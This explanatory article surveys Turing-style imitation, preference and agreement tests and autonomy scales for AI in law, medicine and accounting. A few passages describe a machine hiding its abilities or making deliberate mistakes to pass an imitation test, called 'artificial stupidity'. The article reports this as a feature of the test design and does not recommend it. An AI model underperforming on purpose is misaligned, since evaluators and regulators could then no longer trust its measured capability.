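# Turing-Style Tests for Autonomous AI in Law, Medicine and Accounting

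## Turing's imitation game and its professional versions

In the Turing test, someone puts written questions to a machine and a human without seeing either, and tries to work out which is which. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 as a substitute for the question of whether machines can think. People in law, medicine and accounting have since borrowed the arrangement to help decide when an AI system may advise a client, renew a prescription or close a set of accounts without a qualified human checking the result.

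### The game of 1950

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) started from a parlour game for three people. An interrogator questions a man and a woman, known only as X and Y, and must decide which is which. The two sit apart from the interrogator and type their replies to hide their voices. The man tries to mislead the interrogator. The woman tries to help, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before.

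Later in the paper, Turing gave the woman's part to a man, and the version that most people now call the Turing test follows from that change. In this version, the interrogator, whom later writers usually call the judge, questions one human and one machine in writing and says which is the machine. The judge measures the machine against the human, who is called the human comparator.

Turing wanted to avoid a dispute over the meaning of "think". He argued that if common usage fixed the meaning, an opinion poll could settle whether machines think, which he found absurd. He replaced the question with a game scored by how often judges get the answer wrong. Because replies are typed, the game tests intellect separately from the body, and a machine doesn't need artificial skin to do well. The judge may ask about almost anything (Turing's own samples were a sonnet, a sum and a chess endgame) but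 may not demand a practical demonstration. The format therefore suits professional questions about tax or tenancy, but not physical tasks such as feeling a patient's abdomen or counting stock in a warehouse.

Turing also remarked that examiners already use the game, without the human comparator, in the viva voce, an oral examination to find out whether a candidate understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". The viva is much closer than the parlour game to how professions admit their members.

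Turing conceded that the game might be unfair to the machine. A man pretending to be a computer would give himself away at once by his slow arithmetic, and a machine might likewise do something that should count as thinking but is unlike what a man does. He replied that this objection doesn't matter if a machine does play well. A pass is therefore some evidence of thinking, even though a failure may be very little evidence against it. A machine may also have to hide its strengths to pass. Turing expected it to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, which no client would want from an accountant. *Learning to Play* (2026) makes a similar point about chess, where playing too strongly would expose the machine.

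Turing predicted that within about fifty years an "average interrogator" would identify the machine correctly no more than 70 per cent of the time after five minutes of questioning. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, finds two reasons for choosing average judges. Turing thought that people who can explain and predict a machine's behaviour lose the temptation to see intelligence in it, so experts on machines would lean towards a verdict of "mere mechanism". A verdict from ordinary people would also show that public opinion had changed. Gonçalves reads the game as a thought experiment aimed at critics who believed that no machine would master language, not as an examination for real machines. If that is right, the professional versions depart from Turing's purpose by testing real machines. This hardly affects their usefulness, but it means that they can't draw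 authority from his name and have to be justified by their own design.

### Experts as judges and as comparators

Ordinary judges are a poor choice when the subject is specialised, as the first Loebner Prize, a public chatbot contest held in 1991, showed. Its organisers limited each conversation to one subject because no program could yet handle a free-ranging discussion (Discover, 1992), but they did not bring in judges who knew the subjects. One judge mistook a human participant for a program, reasoning that no human would know so much about Shakespeare. Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, concluded that the contest had no clear purpose and that its design prevented any useful outcome.

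Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, narrowed the test's subject and changed its judges. He had spent decades on expert systems, programs that use a large body of knowledge about one area, such as a branch of medicine, to solve problems in it. Some performed at a world-class level, but by his account none would have passed Turing's test, because they could do nothing else. In *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence* (2003), Feigenbaum objected that Turing's judge has to combine every aspect of intelligence into one verdict. A machine that matched Einstein at physics but handled everyday language badly would fail. He proposed testing depth of reasoning instead of breadth.

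In the Feigenbaum test, the organisers pick three fields from natural science, engineering or medicine. Feigenbaum's example was astrophysics, computer science and molecular biology. In each field, one member of the US National Academies plays against the computer, and another member from that field judges without knowing which player is which. The judge sets problems and asks for explanations and theories, as one might with a colleague. The organisers can repeat the game with other pairs of members to make the result more statistically reliable. They can also hold it in the field's jargon, so that clumsy general English does not count against the machine. The computer passes if, in one of the three fields, the judge cannot reliably tell it from the human.

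Feigenbaum's version has a judge who can spot errors. An astrophysicist can tell a sound derivation from a fluent imitation and press where an answer looks thin, while a lay judge can only go by fluency. The test can't support claims about general intelligence, because a pass in molecular biology is no evidence of skill at sonnets or small talk. That limitation seems well worth accepting for professional purposes, since a patient has little use for a doctor's skill at passing for human in conversation. Feigenbaum thought his version more manageable than the general game, but chatbots have since passed the general game, including GPT-4.5 according to *Assessing LLMs in Art Contexts* (2025).

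Two features of the proposal fit licensing less well. First, Feigenbaum compares the machine with the elite of a field, whereas a licence to practise requires only competence, so his standard may be far too high for routine work. Second, his judge still has to tell the machine from the human, and a machine that made the same mistakes as human experts would be hard to identify, so an error matters only if it looks unlike theirs. As Feigenbaum saw, a machine well beyond human ability would be easy to identify, because it would offer theories that no human had yet reached.

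### PARRY and the psychiatrists

Experts had served as judges in a test of this kind three decades before Feigenbaum's paper. At Stanford, Kenneth Colby and his colleagues wrote PARRY, a program that simulated a paranoid patient in a first psychiatric interview. It matched each typed sentence against word patterns and classified it as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. An insult raised a variable labelled anger, a threat raised one labelled fear, and mistrust rose with both. The program then used these levels and the topic to pick a reply from lists of prewritten sentences.

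Colby's group chose paranoia because an indistinguishability test needs experts who agree on what they are looking at, and psychiatrists agreed about paranoia in 85 to 95 per cent of cases, an unusually high rate for a psychiatric category. In an initial study, *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation* (1971), Colby, Hilf and colleagues had eight psychiatrists each interview a real patient and PARRY by teletype and score every reply for paranoia from 0 to 9. Another 33 psychiatrists scored the transcripts. The researchers told none of them that a program was taking part, because they had learnt that judges who know this try to unmask the computer and stop conducting a psychiatric interview. In 35 of the 41 paired ratings, the judge scored either the patient or PARRY as more paranoid overall, and PARRY scored higher in 15 of those.

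The experiment that people remember came a year later. *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews* (Colby and Hilf, 1972) again used interviews in which eight psychiatrists had each questioned a patient and the program without knowing that one was a program. Colby and Hilf mailed matched pairs of transcripts to 100 psychiatrists drawn at random from professional directories. This time they disclosed that one interview in each pair was with a computer and asked which. Then, reasoning that psychiatrists know patients but not programs, they sent the same material to 100 randomly chosen members of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists.

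| Judges | Replies | Right | Wrong | 95% confidence interval for the share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrists | 41 | 21 (51%) | 20 (49%) | about 36% to 66% |
| Computer scientists | 67 | 32 (48%) | 35 (52%) | 36% to 60% |

Both groups did about as well as chance, but the intervals are wide and fewer than half of the psychiatrists answered. The larger weakness is that the judges only read transcripts and could not ask follow-up questions. Colby and Hilf said that PARRY would fail if judges who knew both psychiatry and computing conducted the interviews themselves.

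Colby and Hilf's next study, *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes* (1973), cast more doubt on the method. They built a version of PARRY that ignored what the interviewer typed and gave its stock replies at random. Of 69 psychiatrists who read its transcripts beside those of real patients, 34 identified the machine and 35 did not. By this measure, the random version did as well as the one that tried to answer the questions.

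Ratings revealed differences between the versions that asking judges to identify the machine had not. When psychiatrists rated PARRY and the patients on twelve qualities, PARRY scored significantly higher on six, including failure to understand language, thought disorder and mistrust. It scored significantly lower on delusions, averaging 1.51 against the patients' 3.06. The random version scored worse than PARRY on thought disorder and bizarreness. Colby and Hilf concluded that asking experts to identify the machine is too coarse a test, and that rating several qualities is more useful because it shows a builder what to fix.

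PARRY also simulated a patient rather than a professional, which limits what the case can show about lawyers or doctors. A paranoid patient has no duty to be correct, relevant or even coherent, so the role excused the program's failures. When an early version misunderstood a question and wandered off the point, three clinicians mistook the software fault for a symptom and diagnosed brain damage. A lawyer who answered a client's questions at random would probably not get the same benefit of the doubt.

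### Three kinds of test, on one question

Suppose a tenant finds a notice on her door telling her to leave within fourteen days because she owes rent. She has since paid half of it, and she asks whether she has to go. An AI system and a housing lawyer each write her an answer separately.

In an imitation test, judges try to tell a machine's answers from those of a human, such as a lawyer, and the machine does well if they cannot. Turing's game, Feigenbaum's version and the 1972 PARRY experiment are all imitation tests.

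In a preference test, judges who do not know the source of the two answers say which is better, or give each a score. They do not have to guess who wrote each one. They might consider whether the answer states the law correctly, whether it deals with the part payment and whether the tenant could act on it. The PARRY ratings were similar, although they measured symptoms rather than quality.

An agreement test measures how often the system reaches the same decision as qualified professionals on the same case. Someone first has to reduce the tenant's question to a decision, such as whether the notice is valid or defective. The researchers then give the system and the lawyers a few hundred such notices and count the matching decisions, regardless of how the advice is worded.

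The tests can give different results for the same system. Suppose the system always produces two tidy pages with every deadline in order, while the lawyer sends five hurried lines. Judges would identify the machine every time, so it would fail the imitation test, but they might well prefer its advice. Now suppose the system and the lawyer overlook the same defect in the notice. They agree perfectly and no judge can tell them apart, but the tenant moves out of a home she could have kept. Ranking the answers would not reveal the mistake either, so a judge would have to check each answer against the law.

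### Capability, autonomy and permission

Even a well-designed test of the tenant's question does not settle what should happen next, because "can the AI do this?" combines three questions that need different kinds of answers.

The first is capability, meaning whether the system can do the work. In this case, that means producing advice as good as a competent lawyer's when given the notice and the facts. Imitation, preference and agreement tests mostly provide evidence about this, in different ways and only for the kinds of cases the testers chose.

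Autonomy means doing the work without a human reviewing the system's decisions. A system that gets one notice in fifty wrong may be a fine assistant to a lawyer who reads every draft, but without that lawyer, one tenant in fifty acts on bad advice. Working alone also requires skills that a tidy test question doesn't exercise. A tenant may leave out that she lives in subsidised housing, where other rules could apply, so the system has to ask. She may mention in passing that the landlord has already changed the locks, and the system has to recognise that she may need a human's help at once. If the testers supply all the relevant facts in advance, a high score is weak evidence that the system would do either.

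Permission concerns whether the system may lawfully do the work. A law graduate may know enough to answer the tenant correctly without supervision, but she has no right to do so before her admission to the bar. Feigenbaum could ignore permission because astrophysicists don't need a licence. Legislatures, courts and licensing bodies decide who may act in law, medicine and parts of accounting, such as signing an audit. They can take a test result into account, but they can also refuse a system that passed or admit one that nobody has tested properly.

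## Levels of autonomy: what a pass would permit

A regulator who accepts a test result still has to decide what the system may do. The regulator could let it draft letters for a lawyer to rewrite, send routine letters unless somebody objects, or handle a client's whole case unsupervised. A salesperson might call any of these "autonomous". Scales of autonomy divide the range into numbered levels, so that a licence or sales contract can specify one. Several of the professional scales copy a scale for cars.

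### The driving scale

SAE International, an association of engineers that writes vehicle standards, sorts driving systems into six levels in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016. The levels depend on how the person and the system divide the work of steering and controlling speed, watching the road and responding to events, and taking over when something goes wrong.

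At Level 0 the driver does all the driving. A Level 1 system either steers or controls speed, as adaptive cruise control does. A Level 2 system does both, while the driver watches the road and corrects the system. From Level 3 upwards the system does all the driving, including watching the road. The person in a Level 3 car need not supervise but must take over when alerted. At Level 4 nobody has to take over, because the system brings the car to a safe stop, for example on the hard shoulder. A Level 5 system does the same on any road where a typically skilled human could reasonably drive.

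Levels 1 to 4 apply only within what SAE International calls an "operational design domain", a set of conditions such as road type, weather, speed and time of day. An accurate description needs both the level and the domain, for example "Level 4, at low speeds, in designated city centres". Airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades because they follow a fixed, enclosed course. A Level 3 car that copes with rain and mixed traffic on open roads is much harder to build, despite its lower number. Partly for this reason, SAE International says that the levels don't rank systems by merit or sophistication.

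The manufacturer assigns a car's level of driving automation according to what it designed the system to do, not according to a test result. SAE International considers it impossible to specify a complete set of tests that would verify a level. If the person in a Level 3 car falls asleep, the car is still at Level 3 and that person is still responsible for taking over. A Level 4 prototype stays at Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it. A buyer can therefore learn from the level who is supposed to do what, but not how well the car drives.

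### Eliot's levels for legal reasoning

Lance Eliot, an AI scientist and fellow at Stanford's centre for legal informatics, adapted the driving scale to law because he thought vendors of legal software were making claims that nobody could check. *An Ontological AI-and-Law Framework for the Autonomous Levels of AI Legal Reasoning* (Eliot, 2020) proposes seven levels, including one for reasoning beyond human ability.

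| Level | Name | Eliot's examples or description | Status in August 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | Manual work on paper | In use |
| 1 | Simple assistance | Word processing, spreadsheets, online legal documents | Widely in use |
| 2 | Advanced assistance | Searches in ordinary language, machine learning to predict cases | Some in use |
| 3 | Semi-autonomous | Knowledge-based systems and machine learning for legal reasoning | Mostly prototypes and research |
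| 4 | Domain autonomous | Versed in one legal domain only | None yet |
| 5 | Fully autonomous | Versatile across all legal domains | None yet |
| 6 | Superhuman | Exceeds human legal reasoning | Indeterminate |

The last column is more than two years older than ChatGPT, so it is a record of 2020 and no guide to the present.

Level 4 means autonomy within a limited domain, an idea taken from the driving scale. Eliot allows the domain to be an area of law, such as tax or immigration, or a kind of task, such as contracts or legal research. He recognised that lawyers have no agreed way to divide law into domains, so a vendor could keep narrowing a domain until autonomy within it was trivial. A program that only works out when a fourteen-day notice expires might then qualify for Level 4. Eliot left the problem to later research and pointed out that people use the driving scale even though its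 domains are just as open-ended. That defence seems weaker in law, because a driver can see where the motorway ends, while a client's question about a lease may turn into one about immigration status halfway through the conversation.

The lower boundaries are vague too. Eliot wanted to keep particular techniques out of the definition because techniques change, but his examples for Levels 2 and 3 are mostly techniques, and machine learning appears in both. He relied on a "reasonableness test" to settle borderline cases and suggested that a standards body might one day do the rating.

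Eliot also uses the numbers differently from the engineers he copied. In *Shedding Light on Artificial Intelligence in the Law*, he asks for a kind of Richter scale for legal AI. He imagines a buyer comparing two competing e-discovery tools, which search documents for evidence in a lawsuit, and seeing at once that the Level 3 tool is more autonomous than the Level 2 tool. In *Turing Test and the Practice of Law* (2020), he matches each level from 3 upwards to a form of Turing test, but leaves open what anyone should do once a system reaches Level 4 or above.

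### Medical robots

Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, also started from the driving scale but kept a doctor involved at more of the levels. At Level 0 the robot only follows the user's commands, as when it reproduces a surgeon's hand movements on a smaller scale. A Level 1 robot guides or steadies the surgeon, who stays in continuous control. At Level 2 it carries out a set task, such as sewing a row of stitches along a line the surgeon has marked. A Level 3 robot works out strategies, and the surgeon picks or approves one. At Level 4 it makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision, as a trainee surgeon would. Level 5 needs no human, and Yang and colleagues called it science fiction at the time.

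A Level 4 car needs no human supervision, but a doctor supervises a Level 4 surgical robot. Later writers have blurred the medical definition further. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* (2026) describes Level 4 as independent operation through complete procedures "with minimal human intervention".

Specialists also disagree about where existing machines belong. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) graded 49 robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared, putting 42 at Level 1, four at Level 2 and three at Level 3. One of the Level 3 robots mills bone for knee and hip replacements while the surgeon watches, but *Surgery 4.0* (2026) places robotic bone milling at Level 4. A surgeon controls every movement of the da Vinci robot, so it fits Yang's Level 0, but the scale that Lee and colleagues used begins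 at Level 1. *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* (2024) places the da Vinci at Level 0 when it was approved in 2000 and at Level 2 for tongue operations in 2005. A licence that specified only a level number would lead to the same disagreements.

The levels work better when an observer can see who is doing what. For robots that place dental implants, *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* (2026) assigns Level 1 if the clinician holds the handpiece and Level 2 if the robot drills under supervision. Another remedy is to avoid putting everything on a single scale. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (2022) describes a technical report on medical equipment that separates four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring it. With the bone-milling robot, the software generates a plan, the surgeon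 approves it, the robot cuts and the surgeon monitors. People who disagree about whether the robot is at Level 3 or Level 4 could probably all accept that description.

Yang and colleagues also noted that a robot at Level 5, and possibly at Level 4, would be practising medicine, which the FDA does not regulate. They suggested that the FDA might certify the robot's design while the medical profession licensed the robot, as it licenses human surgeons.

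### Levels named after the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user's involvement. An agent here is software that uses an AI model to take actions, such as searching the web or editing a file. They name each of their five levels after what the user does:

- **Level 1, operator:** the user directs the work and the agent helps on request.
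- **Level 2, collaborator:** the user and the agent share the planning and the tasks, and the user can take over the agent's part.
- **Level 3, consultant:** the agent leads and asks the user for expertise and preferences.
- **Level 4, approver:** the agent turns to the user only when it is stuck or needs consent for a consequential step.
- **Level 5, observer:** the user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, but has no other control.

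Feng and colleagues argue that the developer chooses the level of autonomy. They describe one agent working at each of the five levels with the same model, tools and request. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), by contrast, describes a 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues on which higher autonomy becomes possible as AI grows more capable. That scale also has a "consultant" level, but there the consultant is the AI, which a human calls on when needed.

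*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) already uses the user-role levels to classify the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) similarly grades software work by how people and AI divide authority over it.

Because these levels do not depend on a particular machine or technique, they extend easily to office work. A bookkeeper who enters each transaction with the software's suggestions is an operator. One who approves only the unusual entries is an approver, and one who can only read the log is an observer. The same roles would fit a doctor whose software renews prescriptions.

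| Scale | Range | What mainly sets the level | The human's part at Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE International, driving | 0–5 | Who drives and who takes over | Passenger |
| Eliot, legal reasoning | 0–6 | What the system can do | None, within one legal domain |
| Yang and colleagues, medical robots | 0–5 | How doctor and robot divide control | Supervising doctor |
| Feng and colleagues, AI agents | 1–5 | The role the developer gives the user | Approver |

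### One contract-review system on two scales

Suppose a company buys software to review non-disclosure agreements. In trials, the software works without help and finds and redrafts troublesome clauses as well as the company's lawyers do. It is a candidate for Level 4 on Eliot's scale, since it can do the legal reasoning alone within one domain.

At first, a lawyer at the company opens each agreement, asks the software about particular clauses and accepts or rejects every change. The lawyer is an operator, which is Level 1 on the scale of Feng and colleagues. Six months later, the company lets the software negotiate and return agreements itself, and requires a lawyer's approval only for accepting unlimited liability. The lawyer is now an approver, which is Level 4, although the software's legal knowledge has not changed.

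Its grade on Eliot's scale would not have changed, because Eliot grades what the technology can do, regardless of how a particular office uses it. He says it is wrong to put a task at Level 0 when software could do it, even if an office still does it by hand.

The company also has a simple AI tool that reads the names on signed agreements and files each one under the right customer. Nobody checks it or can redirect it, so its user is an observer and it works at Level 5 on the user-role scale. Eliot would probably call it assistance, at Level 1 or 2. When the company first installs the review software, the two scales rank the two systems in opposite orders. A manager who saw the grades from only one scale could not tell whether the better system was also the one running unsupervised.

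### Why a score does not fix a level

The company's choices may be sensible, because the value of checking depends on more than the system's accuracy. Checking a case is worth the money when

*error rate × share of errors the checker catches × cost of an error > cost of the check.*

In an invented example, a system drafts notices that end commercial contracts, and 99 per cent of them are correct. A bad notice costs $50,000. A lawyer charges $100 to check each notice and catches 80 per cent of the errors. Checking saves an average of $400 a notice (0.01 × 0.8 × $50,000), so the lawyer should keep checking them. A second system files documents and gets only 90 per cent of them right, but a misfiled document costs $2 to refile. A clerk who caught every error would save an average of 20 cents a document and cost perhaps $1, so the filing system should run without a checker even though it is less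 accurate.

Accuracy still matters, because with these figures the company could drop the lawyer's check once fewer than one notice in 400 was wrong. But that threshold applies only to this task and this lawyer. If she grew bored and caught only 20 per cent of the errors, her check would barely pay for itself at the present error rate, and it might be more sensible to fix the check than to remove it. Feng and colleagues worry that approvers will rubber-stamp in this way. They also point out that when material is too complex for the user to follow, involving the user may introduce errors the agent would have avoided.

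The formula leaves out harms that money cannot repair, and averages hide rare disasters. Assigning a level of autonomy does not solve either problem. Lee and colleagues caution that these levels don't fully classify risk, because risk depends on the procedure.

Feng and colleagues propose a method for converting a score into a level, called assisted evaluation. The tester first chooses a threshold, say 95 per cent of tasks completed correctly, and runs the agent without help. If the agent reaches the threshold, it counts as Level 5. If not, a standby user starts giving approvals, then advice, and becomes more involved in each round until the agent succeeds. The agent's level corresponds to the least help it needed to reach the threshold.

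This is more informative than an unaided score because it shows what kind of help the agent needs. But somebody still has to choose the threshold, and 95 per cent may be more than enough for filing but dangerously low for termination notices. The result is best read as an upper limit on autonomy, since it shows that the agent can meet the threshold with that little help. The company must decide separately whether to allow that much autonomy, and it can choose a lower level, consistent with Feng and colleagues' view that autonomy is a design choice.

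### What a level has to specify

"Level 4" would tell a tester almost nothing about the company's contract-review software. A testable permission might instead read as follows:

> The software handles mutual non-disclosure agreements of up to ten pages, in English and under New York law, and returns them without prior review. A contracts lawyer reads one in twenty within two working days. If a clause falls outside company policy, the software holds the agreement and alerts the duty lawyer, who takes over within four hours.

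The test should include some cases from just outside the system's domain, such as an agreement under French law or a software licence with "non-disclosure agreement" in its title. A system that works alone has to detect when a case falls outside its domain, as SAE International expects Level 3 and Level 4 driving systems to do with their own limits. A test made up entirely of suitable cases wouldn't show whether the system can do this.

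The tester also knows who checks the work, and can test that person along with the software. When the check happens matters as much as who does it. In an older ten-level scale by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, which Eliot reproduces, a computer may act only after a human approves, allow a limited time for a veto, act first and report afterwards, or act and report only if asked. The software could give the same answers under each arrangement, but only approval or a veto can stop a mistake before it reaches the client. Supervision can also change over time, as in Utah's prescribing pilots, which reduce it in phases.

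For some clients and patients, a system that stops and does nothing may cause the harm that stopping was meant to prevent. A car in trouble can usually pull over, and an unsigned non-disclosure agreement can usually wait until morning, but a tenant with fourteen days to answer a notice can't wait indefinitely, and neither can a patient who has run out of insulin. The permission therefore has to name a qualified person who will take escalated cases in time, and the tester has to check whether that person responds.

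Such a permission should also lapse when the system changes. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body states the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may work, given its model, tools and setting. A change to any of these can invalidate the certificate, and the developer must then renew it, though a minor update might need only a quick review. Under that rule, the company could not switch to a newer model without renewing the certificate, even if the new model had scored higher in every trial.

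## Proposed Turing tests for lawyers and judges

Before 2020, legal writers had suggested using the Turing test to check legal software, but according to Eliot, none had explained in detail how to run one. His *Turing Test and the Practice of Law* divides the test into nine elements and describes how each should change with the level of autonomy. In a legal newspaper article, *Importance of the Turing Test for AI and the law*, Eliot (2020) added that such a test could become crucial if legal AI needs certification.

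### Eliot's nine elements

The judge is called the *inquirer*, which Eliot thought less hostile than Turing's "interrogator". The *human participant* is the human comparator, and the *AI-based legal reasoner* is the system under test, which developers may build in any way they like. The judge makes up the *queries*, including follow-ups, and both players may word their *answers* as they please. Eliot wanted explicit *rules* because Turing's were so loose that a judge could ask one player a single question and ignore the other. *Observers* watch the test, which gives outsiders more reason to trust the result. The *conclusion* is the verdict and the weight given to it.

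The last element, the *reverse test*, has two meanings. Either the judge tries to identify the human instead of the machine, which is much the same task, or the human tries to pass for the machine. Eliot included it for completeness and did not argue for its value.

At Levels 0 to 2 the software only assists a lawyer, so Eliot marks all nine elements "not applicable". From Level 3 upwards, his grid looks like this:

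| Element | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inquirer | Expert preferred | Expert in the domain | Several experts | Topmost experts |
| Human participant | Expert | Expert in the domain | Several experts | Topmost experts |
| AI legal reasoner | Minimal | One domain | All domains | All domains "plus" |
| Queries | Minimal | One domain | All domains | All domains "plus" |
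| Answers | Minimal | One domain | All domains | All domains "plus" |
| Rules | Minimal | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Observers | Anyone | Specialists in the domain | Lawyers from many domains | Lawyers and others |
| Conclusion | "Notable" at most | Domain-only pass | Full pass | Exemplary pass |
| Reverse test | Useful but not substantive | Useful in the domain | Useful overall | Useful overall |

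Eliot does not expect a Level 3 system to pass, but he would run the test anyway to see how far the system has come and what it still lacks. Because the questions at this level are shallow, a pass would count only as "notable".

At Level 5, the judge has to test every area of law, since any untested area would leave the result in doubt. No single lawyer knows them all, so the judge and the human comparator must both be committees. A Level 5 system would have to match a group of specialists that few clients could afford to hire.

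The tester has to estimate the system's level before choosing a column. The grid is therefore more useful for checking a vendor's claim to a particular level than for grading a system with no claimed level.

### A Level 4 test for tenancy law

Suppose a vendor says that its system can advise on residential tenancies without a lawyer. The judge would be a lawyer with years of experience in tenancy disputes, and the human comparator would be another. The judge might begin by asking both players whether a landlord may keep a deposit to replace a twelve-year-old carpet that the tenant stained. If both answer sensibly, the judge can change the facts and ask what would happen if the tenant had agreed in writing to pay for a new carpet. The judge can also ask what evidence the players would want and what the tenant should do if the landlord never replies. The judge would go on to repairs, rent increases,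 subletting and eviction notices, but could not ask about a divorce or a mortgage, because Level 4 queries stay inside the domain.

Eliot asks for rigorous rules but doesn't write them, so the organisers would have to. They would probably require the judge to ask both players the same opening questions. They might also delay the system's replies and remove its formatting, so that speed and tidy headings don't reveal which player it is. A lawyer who usually acts for landlords and one who usually acts for tenants could observe. In a reverse round, the human comparator would try to write like the system. If she succeeded by adding a warning to every sentence, that would suggest to the developers that their system often adds warnings.

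If the judge cannot identify the system, the system receives a "domain-only pass". This would be evidence that the system can discuss tenancy law much as a specialist does. It would not support letting the system advise on mortgages. It also would not show that the system can recognize when to escalate a case that leaves its domain, because the grid excludes such cases from the test.

Eliot recognised that legal reasoning may depend on general intelligence, which is a deeper difficulty with keeping to one domain. For example, a lawyer judging whether a repair was urgent has to know something about boilers and babies as well as leases.

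### What Eliot left unsettled

Eliot calls the grid a "strawman", meaning a first draft for others to correct, and suggests that later researchers might replace its short labels with scores or weights. A regulator would need much more than that, because Eliot sets no number of trials, minimum length or pass mark. He thinks that a single trial proves little, since a test judge who flipped a coin would pass any system half the time, and that organisers should perhaps repeat the test. He also considers five minutes too short for a proper inquiry.

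Eliot was also uneasy that the same judge asks the questions, assesses the answers and gives the verdict, and may be swayed by a favourite question. A separate evaluator could read the answers afresh, but he left that idea to future research.

Eliot lets the human comparator use a computer, because without one she would reveal herself as human on the first long calculation. But he limits her access to AI, because if she could consult the system under test, the judge might be comparing it with itself. A lawyer who normally drafts with AI would therefore have to work in an unfamiliar way. The test would then compare the system with a lawyer deprived of her usual tools, but a client wants to know how it compares with the lawyer he would otherwise hire.

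### When the system is better than the experts

At Level 6, where the system exceeds human legal reasoning, the test design no longer works. Eliot admits that nobody knows what superhuman legal ability would involve, and that the test's designers would be less intelligent than the system taking it. He suggests asking questions that human lawyers have so far been unable to answer. But, as Feigenbaum recognized with his own test, a system that answered one would reveal that it was a machine and therefore fail.

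The system could pass by withholding the answer, a ploy that Eliot says some call "artificial stupidity", but passing would be weak evidence that it had reached Level 6. If its replies look just like those of the best human lawyers, the judge has seen human-level reasoning, which is Level 5 on Eliot's scale. More trials or better judges would not help, because a system passes an imitation test by resembling humans, and a Level 6 system is by definition unlike them.

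According to Kieffaber (2025), the greatest human chess player could face the strongest engine ten thousand times without once managing a draw. Livermore and Rockmore, in *The Law Search Turing Test*, report that expert Go players called the play of DeepMind's AlphaZero program "alien" and "inhuman". They also observe that recent challenges for AI, which one of them calls "Terminator tests", have been less about seeming human than about beating humans.

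A Terminator test would suit a superhuman lawyer better than an imitation test, but it needs a way to tell who won. In chess the rules determine the winner, but in law somebody has to judge which answer is better, and they may be unable to if the better answer is far enough beyond what lawyers currently understand.

The problem can also appear well below Level 6. Testers might recognise a tenancy system as a machine if it could recall every reported decision on deposits. At the first Loebner Prize, some contest judges mistook a human for a computer because she knew so much about Shakespeare.

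### A test for legal search

Livermore and Rockmore applied Turing's idea to legal search, which means finding the cases and statutes that bear on a question. *Modeling law search as prediction* (Dadgostari, Guim et al., 2020), which both co-wrote, develops a way to score a program's search against human choices.

They first define a document as relevant to a legal search if the dominant legal community understands it to bear on the question. A lawyer looks for authorities that a judge will accept, and a judge looks for ones that a higher court will accept. Searching well therefore means correctly predicting what other lawyers would choose.

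The researchers used 9,575 opinions of the US Supreme Court from 1946 to 2005. In one task, they removed the citations from an opinion and had the program predict them from the subjects the opinion discussed. In the other, law students looked for opinions related to a given one, and the program had to predict which ones they had found.

The researchers scored the predictions on *precision*, the share of the program's results that are correct, and *recall*, the share of the correct results that the program found. The opinions cited 12 earlier cases on average. If a program returns ten cases for an opinion that cites 12, and six of the ten are among those 12, its precision is 60 per cent and its recall is 50 per cent.

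The most successful of their three search methods learnt from past citations. It gained a point for each case the court had cited and lost a tenth of a point for each case the court had not. From these scores it learnt when to look for more cases on one issue and when to move on to the next. *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal reasoning tasks for language models, also includes a citation prediction task, built from US appeals court opinions published after January 1, 2023.

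Predicting citations is an agreement test, despite the name of Livermore and Rockmore's chapter, because nobody has to guess which list of cases came from the machine. The test measures how closely a program follows lawyers' habits. A program would lose a tenth of a point for finding a helpful precedent that the court had overlooked, which is a minor form of the Level 6 problem. Dadgostari and colleagues accept a related limit. They study what lawyers do from the outside, and say that their approach can't settle which authorities are "truly" relevant.

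The approach also works best if lawyers mostly agree. Livermore, Beling and colleagues argue in *Law Search In The Age Of The Algorithm* (2021) that lawyers do converge on a shared set of materials. But when Mart compared six legal databases in *The Algorithm as a Human Artifact* (2017), she found hardly any overlap among their top ten results, according to the legal news site Above the Law. She traced the differences to the people who designed the search algorithms. Her study compared products, not lawyers, so it doesn't refute convergence, but it suggests that anyone testing for "human-like" search should specify which humans the search is supposed to resemble.

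### Volokh's contest for AI judges

Eugene Volokh, then a law professor at UCLA, avoided the Level 6 problem by not asking anyone to guess which participant is the machine. His *Chief Justice Robots* (2019) proposes the Modified John Henry Test, named after the railway worker in American folklore who raced a steam drill. A program and ten average performers in some field each carry out the same ten tasks. Ten experts then evaluate all the work without knowing who produced it. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average performer. Volokh calls the experts "evaluators", which is clearer than "judges" because some of the performers may be judges in court.

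For example, to test a program that writes legal briefs, ten lawyers and the program would each write ten briefs on the same issues. A panel of retired judges would read all 110 and say which persuaded them most. This is a preference test, so a program that writes better than any human can win even if everyone recognises its style.

Volokh sets a lower standard than Eliot's experts. Under his "Ordinary Schlub Criterion," the program only has to match the average person it would replace. That average depends on the job. A company that hires first-rate translators should compare a program with translators of that quality, and an AI candidate for the Supreme Court should compete with experienced appellate judges. Volokh also wants to weigh mistakes by their seriousness. An interpreter who turns "I didn't do it" into "I did it" does more harm than one who makes several clumsy word choices.

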